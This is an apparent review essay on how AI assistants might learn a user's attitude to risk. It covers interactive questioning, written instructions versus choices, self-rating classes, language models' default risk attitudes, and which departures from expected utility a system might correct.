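A learner that can ask questions can narrow down a person's risk attitude much faster than one that has to wait for informative choices. In the example of the two connections, the traveler's choice shows only whether her $\alpha$ is above or below 0.6. If the chance of missing the flight is $q$, the threshold is $6q$. So if she takes the safer connection when that chance is 10%, the assistant can ask what she would choose at 5%, and her answer shows whether her $\alpha$ is above or below 0.3.

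Each well-chosen question can halve the range that remains. If her $\alpha$ could be anywhere between 0 and 1 and she makes no mistakes, seven such questions narrow the range to less than 0.01. Seven questions with randomly placed dividing lines would leave a range of about 0.22 on average.

In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) extend this idea to cases where the costs are also unknown. Their learner starts with a finite list of candidates, each combining a cost function with a risk measure, and assumes that the true combination is on the list. They prove that for any two candidates, some question has a different answer under each, as long as at least three outcomes with different costs are possible. With only two outcomes, such as making the flight or missing it, everyone would choose the option with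 the smaller chance of missing it, however cautious they were.

After $N$ answers, the learner's confidence in candidate $\ell$ is

$$Q_N(\ell)\propto\exp\left(-k\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Phi_n(\ell)\right)$$

Here $\Phi_n(\ell)$ is how much worse the person's answer to question $n$ would be than the best answer if candidate $\ell$ were right, and $k$ controls how quickly the learner discounts a candidate. The learner can then pick the question that best separates the two leading candidates, or the one that best separates all pairs on average. Cheng and colleagues prove that even random questions would eventually identify the true candidate. In their simulations, the chosen questions identified it significantly faster.

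But people don't always answer consistently. If someone makes an early mistake, repeated halving permanently discards the half of the range that contains the true value. With the formula above, the same mistake only lowers the confidence in the true candidate, and later answers can raise it again.

Good questions may also produce more mistakes. Halving moves toward questions where the traveler likes both options equally, and Agranov and Ortoleva found that people change their answers mostly when neither option is clearly better. Cheng and colleagues' rule may partly avoid this problem, because it gives priority to questions where the leading candidates predict clear preferences for different options. If one of those candidates is right, the person should find the question fairly easy.

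### One attitude per person

All five methods assume that a person has one attitude to risk, which doesn't change while the learner is collecting data. In the driving study, for example, the learner used the same set of probabilities for every maneuver. This assumption may hold for two minutes of driving, but an assistant would learn over months and from many kinds of decisions.

The assumption matters most for the methods that learn by changing the situation. Lazzati and Metelli can narrow down a utility function by combining evidence from several environments only if the same function applies in all of them. If a traveler is bold with money and careful with her health, each new environment will rule out more curves until none is left. If the learner allows for mistakes, it may produce a curve that fits neither her investments nor her medical decisions. A developer could estimate a separate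 attitude for each domain, but the learner would then have fewer choices to use for each estimate.

None of the five learners uses what people say about their attitudes to risk. A traveler might tell an assistant that she'll risk a tight connection on the way home from a vacation but never on the way to a wedding. Her instruction shows that her caution depends on the trip, but a learner with one attitude per person can't represent that. From her bookings alone, it would probably model her as moderately cautious and sometimes making mistakes.

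## Do people convey their risk attitude better in words or through choices?

People convey their risk attitude slightly better through choices than in words, at least if the aim is to predict more choices of the same kind. A simple self-rating may work better than choices among lotteries for predicting how someone behaves in daily life. A language model can use both kinds of evidence, such as a traveler's instruction about a wedding trip and a list of her past bookings.

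### Thirteen choices against written instructions

Ellis and Huang compared words and choices directly in early 2026. They asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs were easy, for example because one lottery was better in every respect. Five were hard, with similar average payments and often more possible outcomes. The other six tested for the common-ratio effect and for contradictions like Allais's.

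Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their own earlier choices. The agent's choices could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that the researchers would use these to grade the agents.

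For each person, Ellis and Huang gave one agent the first 13 choices and another only the instructions. Both ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how many of the new choices each type of agent predicted correctly.

| Evidence about the person | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
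| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, using a standard economic model instead of Claude | 75% |

Choices improved the accuracy of Claude's predictions by nine percentage points over what it could guess about a stranger, and instructions improved it by six. The difference is statistically significant but small, at about one extra correct prediction in every 33.

The economic model in the last row is expected utility with constant relative risk aversion and softmax errors. It did as well as Claude did when given the same choices, and the two made the same prediction 80% of the time. A version with cumulative prospect theory gave similar results. There may not have been much more to predict, because several of the questions came from Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, where people often changed their answers.

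An assistant may not need all 13 choices. Two hard choices, or two of the Allais type, predicted about as well as the written instructions, but two easy ones didn't. This fits Laidlaw and Russell's point that a decision reveals little if nearly everyone would make the same one.

### Why the instructions fell short

Claude's instructions show that text can carry most of the information in the choices. The agent that followed them did significantly better than the one that followed people's instructions, and about as well as the one that saw the choices. Claude's instructions averaged about 1,500 characters, compared with about 240 for people's. Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did, while people used "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude.

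But Claude's text summarized the choices, so this test can't show whether people know something about themselves that their choices don't reveal. The writer's skill also mattered. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it predicted only 71% of choices using its own instructions, but 74% using Claude's.

Instructions worked worst for people who often violated expected utility. Each person had four opportunities to do so in the first 13 choices. A quarter never did, and 23% did so three or four times. The table shows the accuracy that Ellis and Huang's regression implies.

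| Violations | Predicted from instructions | Predicted from choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 78% |
| Two | 69% | 73% |
| Four | 61% | 68% |

Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more to explain. Someone who weights probabilities unevenly would have to describe the weighting as well as how much they value money. Careless answers could also produce apparent violations. That would explain why both columns fall, but wouldn't easily explain why the gap widens, since neither kind of evidence can predict random answers.

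Results also varied widely between people. Choices predicted better for 46% of them, instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked people to hand some decisions to one of the two agents, only 56% of those for whom one agent was better picked it, which isn't significantly better than guessing. Most people picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. An assistant therefore can't rely on users to say which kind of evidence works better for them.

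Ellis and Huang also gave an agent both kinds of evidence and looked at cases where the two kinds pointed to different choices. Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases, and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang connect this difference to training, because Anthropic trains its models on written principles and OpenAI relies on human feedback. That explanation is a guess, since the two models differ in many other ways.

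With Claude, the two agents disagreed on 25% of the choices, and exactly one of them was correct each time. The overall difference of three points must come from these cases, so by a rough calculation, the choices were right in about 56% of them and the instructions in 44%. Claude therefore leaned toward the slightly less accurate source. When the two agents agreed, they were right about 80% of the time.

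### A self-rating and five risk classes

Clatterbuck and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They rank people's general self-reports and records of actual behavior above choices among lotteries. They also advise developers against fitting user models to hypothetical lottery choices.

The case against using lotteries to measure risk attitude draws on a 2014 review by Holt and Laury, which found little evidence that a person's risk attitude in one choice task correlates with their attitude in another. The order of people from most to least cautious changed with the method. Answers also depended on the size of the payoffs, the range of probabilities, and whether people were buying or selling a lottery. The case for self-reports rests mainly on the German survey by Dohmen and colleagues, where one factor explained about 60% of the variation in people's ratings across domains. The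 later studies in Basel, Berlin and the Netherlands mostly support ranking self-reports above lotteries, although some of their self-reports may simply summarize past behavior.

Clatterbuck and colleagues are more skeptical of self-reports about particular events. A traveler may not remember how early she got to the airport three years ago or which flights she turned down, and she may want to make a good impression. They therefore propose starting with the general 0-to-10 rating of willingness to take risks and sorting users into five classes:

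| Rating | Class | Example: arrival before an international flight |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extreme risk aversion | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Additional risk aversion | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Default | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Additional risk love | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extreme risk love | 1 hour |

Each class has an agent with a preset attitude to risk. The agent then adjusts to the user within each domain. If a user in the second class regularly accepts tight connections, the agent takes a little more risk with her flights but not with her investments. It can also ask whether a layover was too long. If her behavior differs greatly from her rating, the system can move her to another class.

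The proposal requires little effort from users, and five broad classes are less likely than a precise parameter to fit noise in a few answers. But nobody has tested it, and the arrival times are only illustrations. Someone might also arrive late because she hates airports, which the rating wouldn't show. The starting class would also depend on the question. The Dutch respondents rated themselves much bolder about their careers than about their health, so many people would probably belong to different classes in the two domains. The agent would then rely heavily on the later adjustments, which it has to learn partly from choices.

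### A stand-in or a tool

How precisely an assistant must know the user's risk attitude depends on its role. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish proxy agents, which act on the user's behalf and should take risks as the user would, from off-the-shelf tools, whose risk attitudes the developer sets or tightly limits. An assistant that writes emails in someone's name is a natural example of a proxy.

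Their model for a tool is the short menu of funds in a retirement plan. In one example from the broker Charles Schwab, a conservative portfolio with 30% in stocks would have turned $10,000 in 1970 into about $390,000 by 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%. An aggressive one with 80% in stocks would have reached about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. The saver picks from a menu that doesn't include a portfolio entirely in stocks.

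Whether a system should act as a tool or as a stand-in for its user depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser gambles a cautious client's savings without telling her, and wins. The client has lost nothing she valued if she was cautious only to protect her money, but she has lost something if she also cares about not having such risks taken with her savings. If people care about risk only in the first way, the system could be a tool with a different risk attitude from the user's. If they also care in the second way, it should be a stand-in.

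Clatterbuck and colleagues lean toward treating AI assistants as tools rather than as stand-ins for their users. They doubt that developers can get good enough data to build accurate stand-ins, and they argue that limits on risk protect both users and developers from reckless decisions. A grant from OpenAI supported their work, and the recommendation suits developers, but the argument about poor data doesn't depend on either fact. A rough self-rating may be enough to choose a setting for a tool, but a stand-in has to get particular decisions right, which is what Ellis and Huang measured.

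### Do the two findings conflict?

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different things. Ellis and Huang used lottery choices to predict more lottery choices, and some of the new problems were just the old ones with the prizes multiplied by ten. A test like this can't show whether lottery choices predict behavior in daily life, which is what Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt. Ellis and Huang's subjects could also win the money, while a quiz in a travel app would be hypothetical and so open to hypothetical bias.

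The statements also differ, since Ellis and Huang's subjects wrote rules for choosing among lotteries, while Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend a single numerical rating of risk attitude in life generally. Ellis and Huang's result therefore doesn't show that such a rating is a poor guide to how someone lives, nor is the survey evidence a reason to think people can write good instructions.

The two reports agree on some points. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider past behavior highly valid evidence when it is the same kind of action that the assistant will take. Ellis and Huang's paid choices were this kind of evidence about the choices that followed. Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn that instructions fail if users don't know their own risk attitude or can't describe it, and many of Ellis and Huang's subjects seem to have had this problem.

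Ellis and Huang's results still suggest that a travel assistant should first show the user two or three difficult trade-offs, while Clatterbuck and colleagues would first ask for a rating. To find out which is better, researchers could collect ratings, written instructions and itinerary choices from the same travelers and see which best predicts their later bookings. Neither report did this. Choices between itineraries that the assistant then books would probably predict later bookings best, because they are real decisions about travel.

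### Can a language model infer the attitude from a description?

An assistant might also infer a user's attitude to risk from other things it knows about them. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest, for example, that a user who often asks about worst cases may be risk averse. Studies of whether language models can make such inferences have mostly used invented people.

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models from 2024 descriptions of 400 fictional people. One model, Llama 3 8B, labeled 94.5% of the women risk averse but only 24.5% of the men. In a simple investment task, it put $6.33 of every $10 into stocks for men and $5.11 for women. But when it compared lotteries with sure amounts as each person would, the prospect-theory parameters fitted to its answers hardly differed by gender or age.

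The labels matched the direction of average differences in earlier research, but an average difference is a poor reason to label nearly every woman cautious. The labels also couldn't be checked against real people's choices, because no real people were involved. In the published version, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that further training improved the models' handling of losses. Current models are much more capable and may not fail in the same ways, but even a better model can't infer an individual's attitude from her age and gender.

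*Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models* (2026) is closer to an assistant's work. It had models play travelers with assigned profiles. Those playing risk-averse travelers chose the more reliable route 73% of the time, compared with 51% for risk-neutral ones. But in one case, only 17% of the agents playing cautious retired workers chose the reliable route. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared simulated lottery choices with those of real respondents. The simulations matched the real choices less closely in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language.

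Telling a model directly how much risk to take works better than showing it example choices, but it is imprecise. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave small open models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. One model scored 22.7 by default, 44.6 when told to be bold and 15.9 when told to be cautious. The instructions moved the score in the right direction but didn't specify how far. Showing the models example choices gave unstable results. Ellis and Huang had more success with 13 examples and a much larger model, so the instability may be a weakness of small models.

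Following a stated attitude closely can also be a mistake. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models based their investment advice almost entirely on clients' reported risk tolerance and gave little weight to whether clients could afford a loss, which depends on things like their income and how soon they need the money. A bold client who needs her savings next year could get a portfolio that matches her answer but is unsuitable for her.

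### Does the model's own attitude get in the way?

Models differ in how they decide for a user when the evidence about that user's preferences is inconclusive. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked nine models to value an even-odds gamble worth 10 tokens on average. The models chose for themselves, for another AI, or for a human whose preferences they had to estimate. Five were more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. Claude Opus 5, for example, valued the gamble at 9.1 tokens for itself and 8.0 for a person. The other four made no meaningful distinction, and GPT-5.6 stayed close to risk neutral whoever would receive the tokens. Most of Holt and Laury's subjects were risk averse, so a risk-neutral default would take too much risk for people like them.

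Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk averse when choosing between investments, to a degree that varied by developer. Mikaelson and colleagues found that older OpenAI models were closer to neutral when they could reason first. The difference may come partly from the task, since Buchanan and Foster made the models answer at once with a single letter. A model's default risk attitude, like a person's, is therefore hard to describe with one number, because it may vary with the task.

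Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to act on chosen levels of risk aversion, and its behavior matched those levels closely. Wang and colleagues found that training was the most stable way to change a model's risk attitude. So a developer who knows a user's risk attitude can probably train a model to match it, but training doesn't help the developer learn what that attitude is.

Models also vary less than people do. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 100 people on flying a drone, sorting patients by urgency and investing. Most models ranked about the same from cautious to bold on all three tasks, but the models covered a narrower range than the people did. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), the standard deviation of risk preference was 0.19 among agents running on Llama 3.3 70B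 and 0.33 among people. An assistant that falls back on its model's default risk attitude would treat its users as more alike than they are.

Assigning a model a risk profile can partly override its own risk attitude. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that GPT, Gemini and Llama started with different profiles, but all three changed noticeably when given a level of risk tolerance. Ellis and Huang also got similar accuracy from Claude and GPT-5.4, so a model's own attitude may matter little on average when it has 13 relevant choices or instructions written for the task. An instruction such as "be careful" leaves more to the model's default, so without other information, one model might book the long layover and another the tight connection.

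## Which departures from expected utility should a system respect, and which should it correct?

A system has good reason to correct a departure from expected utility if the person misunderstood the choice or would want to change their answer after seeing the conflict. Circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, often meet this test. Experiments have found mixed results on whether people see violations like Allais's as mistakes. A system that corrected all such violations would impose a standard of rationality that many users may not share.

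Better predictions of people's choices can't settle which departures a system should correct. Suppose a traveler takes twenty trips a year and always buys $9 cover against a 5% chance of a $100 rebooking fee. She spends $180 a year to avoid an average of $100 in fees. A model could forecast every purchase equally well whether she values the peace of mind or misjudges the odds. Armstrong and Mindermann, who proved that nobody can infer what a person wants from behavior alone, compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. Economists and philosophers have proposed several such assumptions, which lead to different advice about the cover.

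### Removing probability weighting and loss aversion

In 2001, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker proposed using prospect theory to interpret people's answers about risk, and expected utility to work out what is best for them. Suppose a client finds a sure $37 as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and of $100 at 1, expected utility implies that $37 has a utility of 0.50. But with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, people treat a 50% chance of a gain as about 42%, so the corrected utility is 0.42. A risk-neutral client's utility for $37 would be 0.37, so more than half of this client's apparent caution came from underweighting the chance of winning. An adviser would then combine the corrected utilities with the true probabilities.

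The best argument for this approach is that uncorrected answers contradict one another. An adviser can ask which sure amount is as good as a given lottery, or which chance of winning makes a lottery as good as a given sum. Under expected utility, the two questions should give the same utilities, but in practice the utilities differ. In an experiment by Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, the correction removed the difference. If Oprea is right that the patterns of prospect theory come mostly from the difficulty of valuing lotteries, the case for correction is stronger.

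An assistant that took this approach would stop buying the traveler's cover. With the 1992 parameters, overweighting the 5% chance alone makes the cover worth about $8 to her. Loss aversion alone also makes it worth about $8, if she thinks of the fee as a loss and the price of the cover as ordinary spending. Together they make it worth about $21. Without either, it is worth no more than the $5 it pays on average. A sharply curved utility function could also justify paying $9, but it would imply the absurd caution about larger bets that Rabin described.

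Harrison and Ng applied a milder correction to insurance in 2016. They estimated people's risk preferences from lottery choices, then used those preferences to calculate whether the same people gained or lost by buying or declining insurance in the laboratory. Many of the decisions made people worse off, and the share of people who bought insurance was a misleading guide to how much people benefited. Harrison and Ng didn't assume that probability weighting is a mistake, since their method can count it as part of a person's preferences. But they had to trust the lottery choices over the insurance choices, which is hard to justify when different measures of risk preference agree so weakly.

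The main problem with removing both distortions is that doing so assumes expected utility is the right standard for this person. If an unexpected fee would spoil the traveler's day, her loss aversion partly reflects how bad the fee would be for her, and removing it ignores that harm. The parameters are also medians from other people, so the correction might remove a bias she doesn't have. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommended the correction for cases where an adviser can't go back to the client and resolve the contradictions together.

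### Keeping the choices that don't depend on framing

Bernheim and Rangel tried in 2009 to avoid assuming any theory of how people should choose. They distinguish the options in a choice from its frame, meaning anything that may affect the choice without changing what the person gets, such as the order or wording of the options. In their ranking, $x$ is unambiguously better than $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever the frame:

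$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \text{ is never chosen from a set that contains } x$$

This relies only on the person's own choices and never recommends an option over one that the person would always choose instead. Bernheim and Rangel also proved that, if we know what the person would choose from every set of options, the ranking has no cycles. But it can leave some pairs of options unranked.

Suppose the traveler buys the $9 cover when the booking page describes it as a way to "protect this trip", but declines it when the page describes it as a 1 in 20 chance of getting $100 back. Neither buying nor declining is then unambiguously better for her. The assistant may still know that she would buy the cover at $3 and decline it at $25, however the page described it. But there may be a wide range of prices in between at which the assistant can't rank either option above the other.

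That range is likely to be widest where the assistant most needs help, because framing matters most when people find a decision hard. Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst discard choices if there is evidence that the person misunderstood them. If the "protect this trip" page hid the odds, for example, the assistant could ignore purchases made there and conclude that she is better off without the cover. But someone must then decide again which choices are mistakes, a judgment the method was meant to avoid. Someone must also decide what counts as part of the frame. If the words "protect this trip" reassure her, they may be part of what she is buying.

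### Accepting that people may care about the spread

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person can care about the spread of an option's outcomes as well as their average utility. Clatterbuck and colleagues give an example that makes this plausible. One coin flip wins 10 units of utility or loses 1, and another wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both average 4.5, so expected utility theory treats them as equally good, although almost anyone would see a difference.

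Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. It ranks the outcomes from worst ($x_1$) to best ($x_n$), starts with the utility of the worst, and adds each possible improvement weighted by a function $r$ of the chance of doing at least that well:

$$REU=u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least } x_i)\big)\,\big[u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\big]$$

If $r(p)=p$, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p)=p^2$, a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 25%, so the person gives more weight to the worst outcomes. For gains, the formula has the same form as cumulative prospect theory, but Buchak interprets $r$ as part of how the person chooses to pursue their goals, so the theory gives no reason to correct it.

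The theory permits some Allais choices. In the version that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, people tend to choose a sure $1 million over a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also tend to choose a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices are rational under the theory if, for example, $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million and $r(p)=p^2$. If the utility of $1 million is 1, the sure million is worth 1 and the lottery 0.99, while the 10% chance is worth 0.020 and the 11% chance 0.012.

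The same $r$ can justify the traveler's cover, but only if she considers one trip at a time. Suppose her utility is a straight line in dollars. Without cover, the worst outcome on a trip is losing $100, and she has a 95% chance of avoiding that, so the trip's risk is worth

$$-100+0.95^2\times 100=-\$9.75$$

This is worse than paying $9. Suppose instead that she considers all twenty trips together, and that their risks are unrelated. Good and bad luck partly cancel out over a year, and by the same formula, going without cover is worth about −$151, which is better than paying $180 for it. An assistant that handles all her travel could respect her attitude to risk and still advise her to drop the cover.

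People who weight outcomes this way can also fail to follow their own plans. Suppose a game has an 89% chance of paying $1 million at once. Otherwise, the player chooses between a sure $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Beforehand, the person with the Allais preferences above plans to take the sure million, because that plan is worth 1 and planning to gamble is worth 0.99. But if she reaches the choice, the gamble is worth about 1.65, so she wants to take it. An assistant would have to overrule either her plan or her later wish. She could avoid the conflict by committing in advance, but she might have to pay to do so. Someone who maximizes expected utility never has this conflict.

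Even if Buchak is right, her theory would justify only a small part of most people's inconsistency. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) tested all the axioms of expected utility on each subject. For the vast majority, departures from independence, the axiom that Allais choices break and Buchak rejects, were small compared with departures from more basic requirements. These are that a person can rank all the options without circular preferences and never prefers a lottery that is worse in every respect. Buchak's theory includes these requirements too, so it gives no reason to respect violations of them.

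### Denying that there is a hidden preference to recover

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticize economists who try to work out what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. They argue that these economists implicitly assume every person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, and that faulty psychology stops this agent from acting on them. They imagine someone with perfect information, attention and self-control choosing between cake and fruit in a cafeteria. This person might still want cake more when it is at the front of the display. Being influenced by the display isn't an error in reasoning, so removing errors won't necessarily leave a preference that stays the same in every context.

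*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* describes the resulting dilemma with a set of axioms. People's choices often change with context. If what is good for them stays the same, their choices can't always show what it is. Economists who want a consistent standard must therefore sometimes set people's choices aside, and those who defer to people's choices must accept a standard that depends on context.

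On this view, there may be no fact about what the cover is really worth to the traveler. An assistant could tell her the odds, and correct her if she overestimated the chance of the fee, but it couldn't justify canceling the cover on behalf of a more rational version of her. Sugden has argued that economists should instead judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people. The assistant would then keep the cover available, show its price clearly, and let her decide.

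But an assistant acting as her stand-in often has to book without asking, and the value of opportunities doesn't settle whether it should add the cover. There is also a philosophical reply in *The Econ within or the Econ above*. It distinguishes reasoning well from having coherent attitudes, and argues that correcting preferences requires only coherence, which doesn't involve an inner agent. Suppose the traveler always buys the cover but also thinks it is foolish to insure against losses she can easily afford. Her attitudes conflict whether or not she contains a perfect reasoner, so something should change, but she could resolve the conflict by dropping either the cover or the principle.

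### Asking people about their own inconsistencies

One way to decide whether to correct a departure is to ask the person. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) quotes the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who describes a person's underlying preference as an account of what matters most to them that they "can affirm or dispute". Leonard Savage, who developed a leading version of expected utility theory, once reconsidered his own choices in this way. He at first made the choices that Allais predicted, then noticed that they broke one of his own axioms. He reversed one of the choices and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

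Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would do the same. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules of rational choice, using colored circles to stand for lotteries. The subjects could have each rule determine a later choice or make that choice themselves, and their decisions could affect their pay. To check whether people would accept any rule they were shown, the researchers also included the opposite of each one, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A". On average, about 85% of people adopted each of the six rules, and about 10% adopted each opposite.

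The subjects then made 33 choices among lotteries. The researchers had picked these choices because people often break the rules when making them. Adopting a rule didn't help subjects follow it. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed subjects each conflict between their choices and a rule they had adopted. Subjects could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

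| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice when the same question comes up again | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Don't switch between two lotteries because a third is removed | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Don't have circular preferences | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Don't switch when a part that both lotteries share changes | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Don't switch when both lotteries are mixed with the same third one | 34% | 16% | 47% |
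| Don't choose a lottery that is worse in every respect | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six sensible rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All the opposite rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(The remaining cases are those where people did both or made changes that still broke the rule.)

People changed their choices far more often than they dropped a sensible rule, and Nielsen and Rehbeck concluded that many violations are mistakes. The evidence is weaker for independence, the rule about mixing, because people changed their choices in only about a third of these conflicts. However, they also left almost half of the conflicts about clearly worse lotteries unresolved, although 90% had adopted the rule against choosing such lotteries. That many people probably didn't want worse lotteries, so they may often have left conflicts alone because they were tired or didn't see the problem.

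Benjamin and colleagues, who avoided stating any rules, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Each outcome was the amount they could spend per year. The students saw the same choice in several forms, for example as a two-stage gamble and as a single gamble with the combined probabilities. When their answers differed, they saw both together and said whether it made sense to choose differently. They could then change one answer, both or neither. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole procedure.

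Among those who took part twice, conflicts between different forms of a choice fell from 22.4% of possible cases at the start to 8.4% at the end, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. But some students chose differently late in an investment plan depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe option, and this conflict was about as common at the end (14.2%) as at the start (13.9%). Under standard theory, the rejected option is irrelevant, but these students may have cared about what they had given up.

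Reconsidering also cut the variance of the students' random errors by about 70%, as estimated in a model with constant relative risk aversion, and didn't systematically change their average risk aversion. An assistant that asked users to reconsider might therefore measure their attitudes to risk more precisely without making them look bolder or more cautious on average. These students were unusually tolerant of risk, though, and other people might change more.

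### Correcting a mistake or trying to look consistent?

People may revise their answers because they see a mistake, or because they want to seem consistent or please the experimenter. Benjamin and colleagues therefore asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. The students changed these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% when the answers conflicted, so they weren't just changing answers whenever someone asked. But this check can't rule out pressure to be consistent, because there was no conflict to remove when the answers already agreed.

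Students' final answers in the two sessions agreed 72.2% of the time, a small but statistically significant increase from 68.1% for their first answers. If students had only been removing conflicts at random, there would be no reason for their final answers to agree more. In 46% of their explanations for revising, students said they had made a mistake at first, and in 38% they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the standard rules. The second explanation fits Infante and colleagues' view at least as well, because it suggests that the experiment helped form the preference it was meant to uncover.

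Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules are a better test of pressure. In the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit an absurd rule in 20% of conflicts, so some were following whatever rule they saw. In an online version with 500 people, which focused on independence, people changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, the same rate as for its opposite. Those who scored below average on a reasoning test changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average did each about equally often. These results are poor evidence that people who think harder come to accept independence.

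Benjamin and colleagues also point out that a simple rule can look attractive if nobody mentions the reasons for breaking it. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) changed the design to make those reasons easier to see. They left out the absurd rules and showed what both lotteries would pay for each number the computer might draw, so that people could see when they might regret a choice. In one problem, there was a 20% chance that the lottery that was better by standard theory would pay nothing while the other would have paid €30. People reviewed all their choices about a rule together, whether or not they had broken it.

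In Herweg and colleagues' main analysis of 237 people, an average of 61% adopted each of the four rules, well below the 85% that Nielsen and Rehbeck found. Of the violations they could clearly classify, Herweg and colleagues judged about 70% to be intentional and 30% to be mistakes. They didn't test the full independence axiom.

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people revise only if they had adopted a rule and then broken it. This tends to undercount deliberate violations because it leaves out anyone who rejected the rule from the start. Herweg and colleagues include those people but tend to overcount deliberate violations, because they treat anyone who never adopted a rule, broke it and then changed nothing as having broken it on purpose, even if that person wasn't paying attention.

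In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They found good evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, the rule against circular preferences and the rule about removing a third option. They found no such evidence for independence, or even for the rule against choosing a clearly worse lottery, and suggest that people may not recognize violations of the more complex rules. A system could therefore correct circular preferences with some confidence that its user would approve, but it couldn't assume approval for correcting Allais choices.

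None of these experiments involved insurance that people had bought for their own trips, so an assistant would have to ask the traveler about hers. It could show her that she spends $180 a year on insurance and would otherwise pay an average of $100 a year in fees, and give her a reason to keep the insurance and a reason to drop it. Benjamin and colleagues recommend neutral wording. They had told students about choosing one option in one question "but" another in the next, and now think "and" would be better because "but" hints at an error.

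If she decides to drop the cover, none of the four approaches gives the assistant a strong reason to keep buying it. If she understands the figures and keeps it, only the approach that removes probability weighting and loss aversion would clearly support canceling. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker meant that correction for cases where nobody can ask the person.

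## What should a system do when words and choices still disagree?

When a user's words and choices still disagree, a system should become less certain of the user's risk preference, then choose an action by considering how much each possible error would harm the user. Simple ways of combining evidence make the system more certain instead. Asking another question is often sensible, but only if the answer could change what the system does.

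### Fitting survey answers and real choices together

Transport economists have combined records of people's choices with their survey answers for decades. They often can't separate the effects of time and cost using records of real trips, because the two tend to rise together. A survey can vary them separately and ask about trains that don't run yet, but people may not do what they say they would. In *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), Ben-Akiva and Morikawa therefore proposed fitting one model to both kinds of data. They found that commuters' stated intentions could predict behavior if the model corrected for the biases and errors in those statements.

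Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, applied the method to trips by train, bus and car. They gave each option one utility in real life and another in the survey:

$$U^{\text{real}}=\beta^\top x+\alpha^\top w+\varepsilon,\qquad U^{\text{survey}}=\beta^\top x+\gamma^\top z+\varepsilon'$$

Here $x$ contains features such as time and cost, and $\beta$ is how much they matter. The model uses the same $\beta$ in both settings. The term with $w$ affects only real choices, while the term with $z$ affects only survey answers and can capture a tendency to favor the train in them. The random parts $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ can differ in size, which lets the researchers estimate whether one source is noisier. To forecast behavior, they used the first equation with the $\beta$ estimated from both sources.

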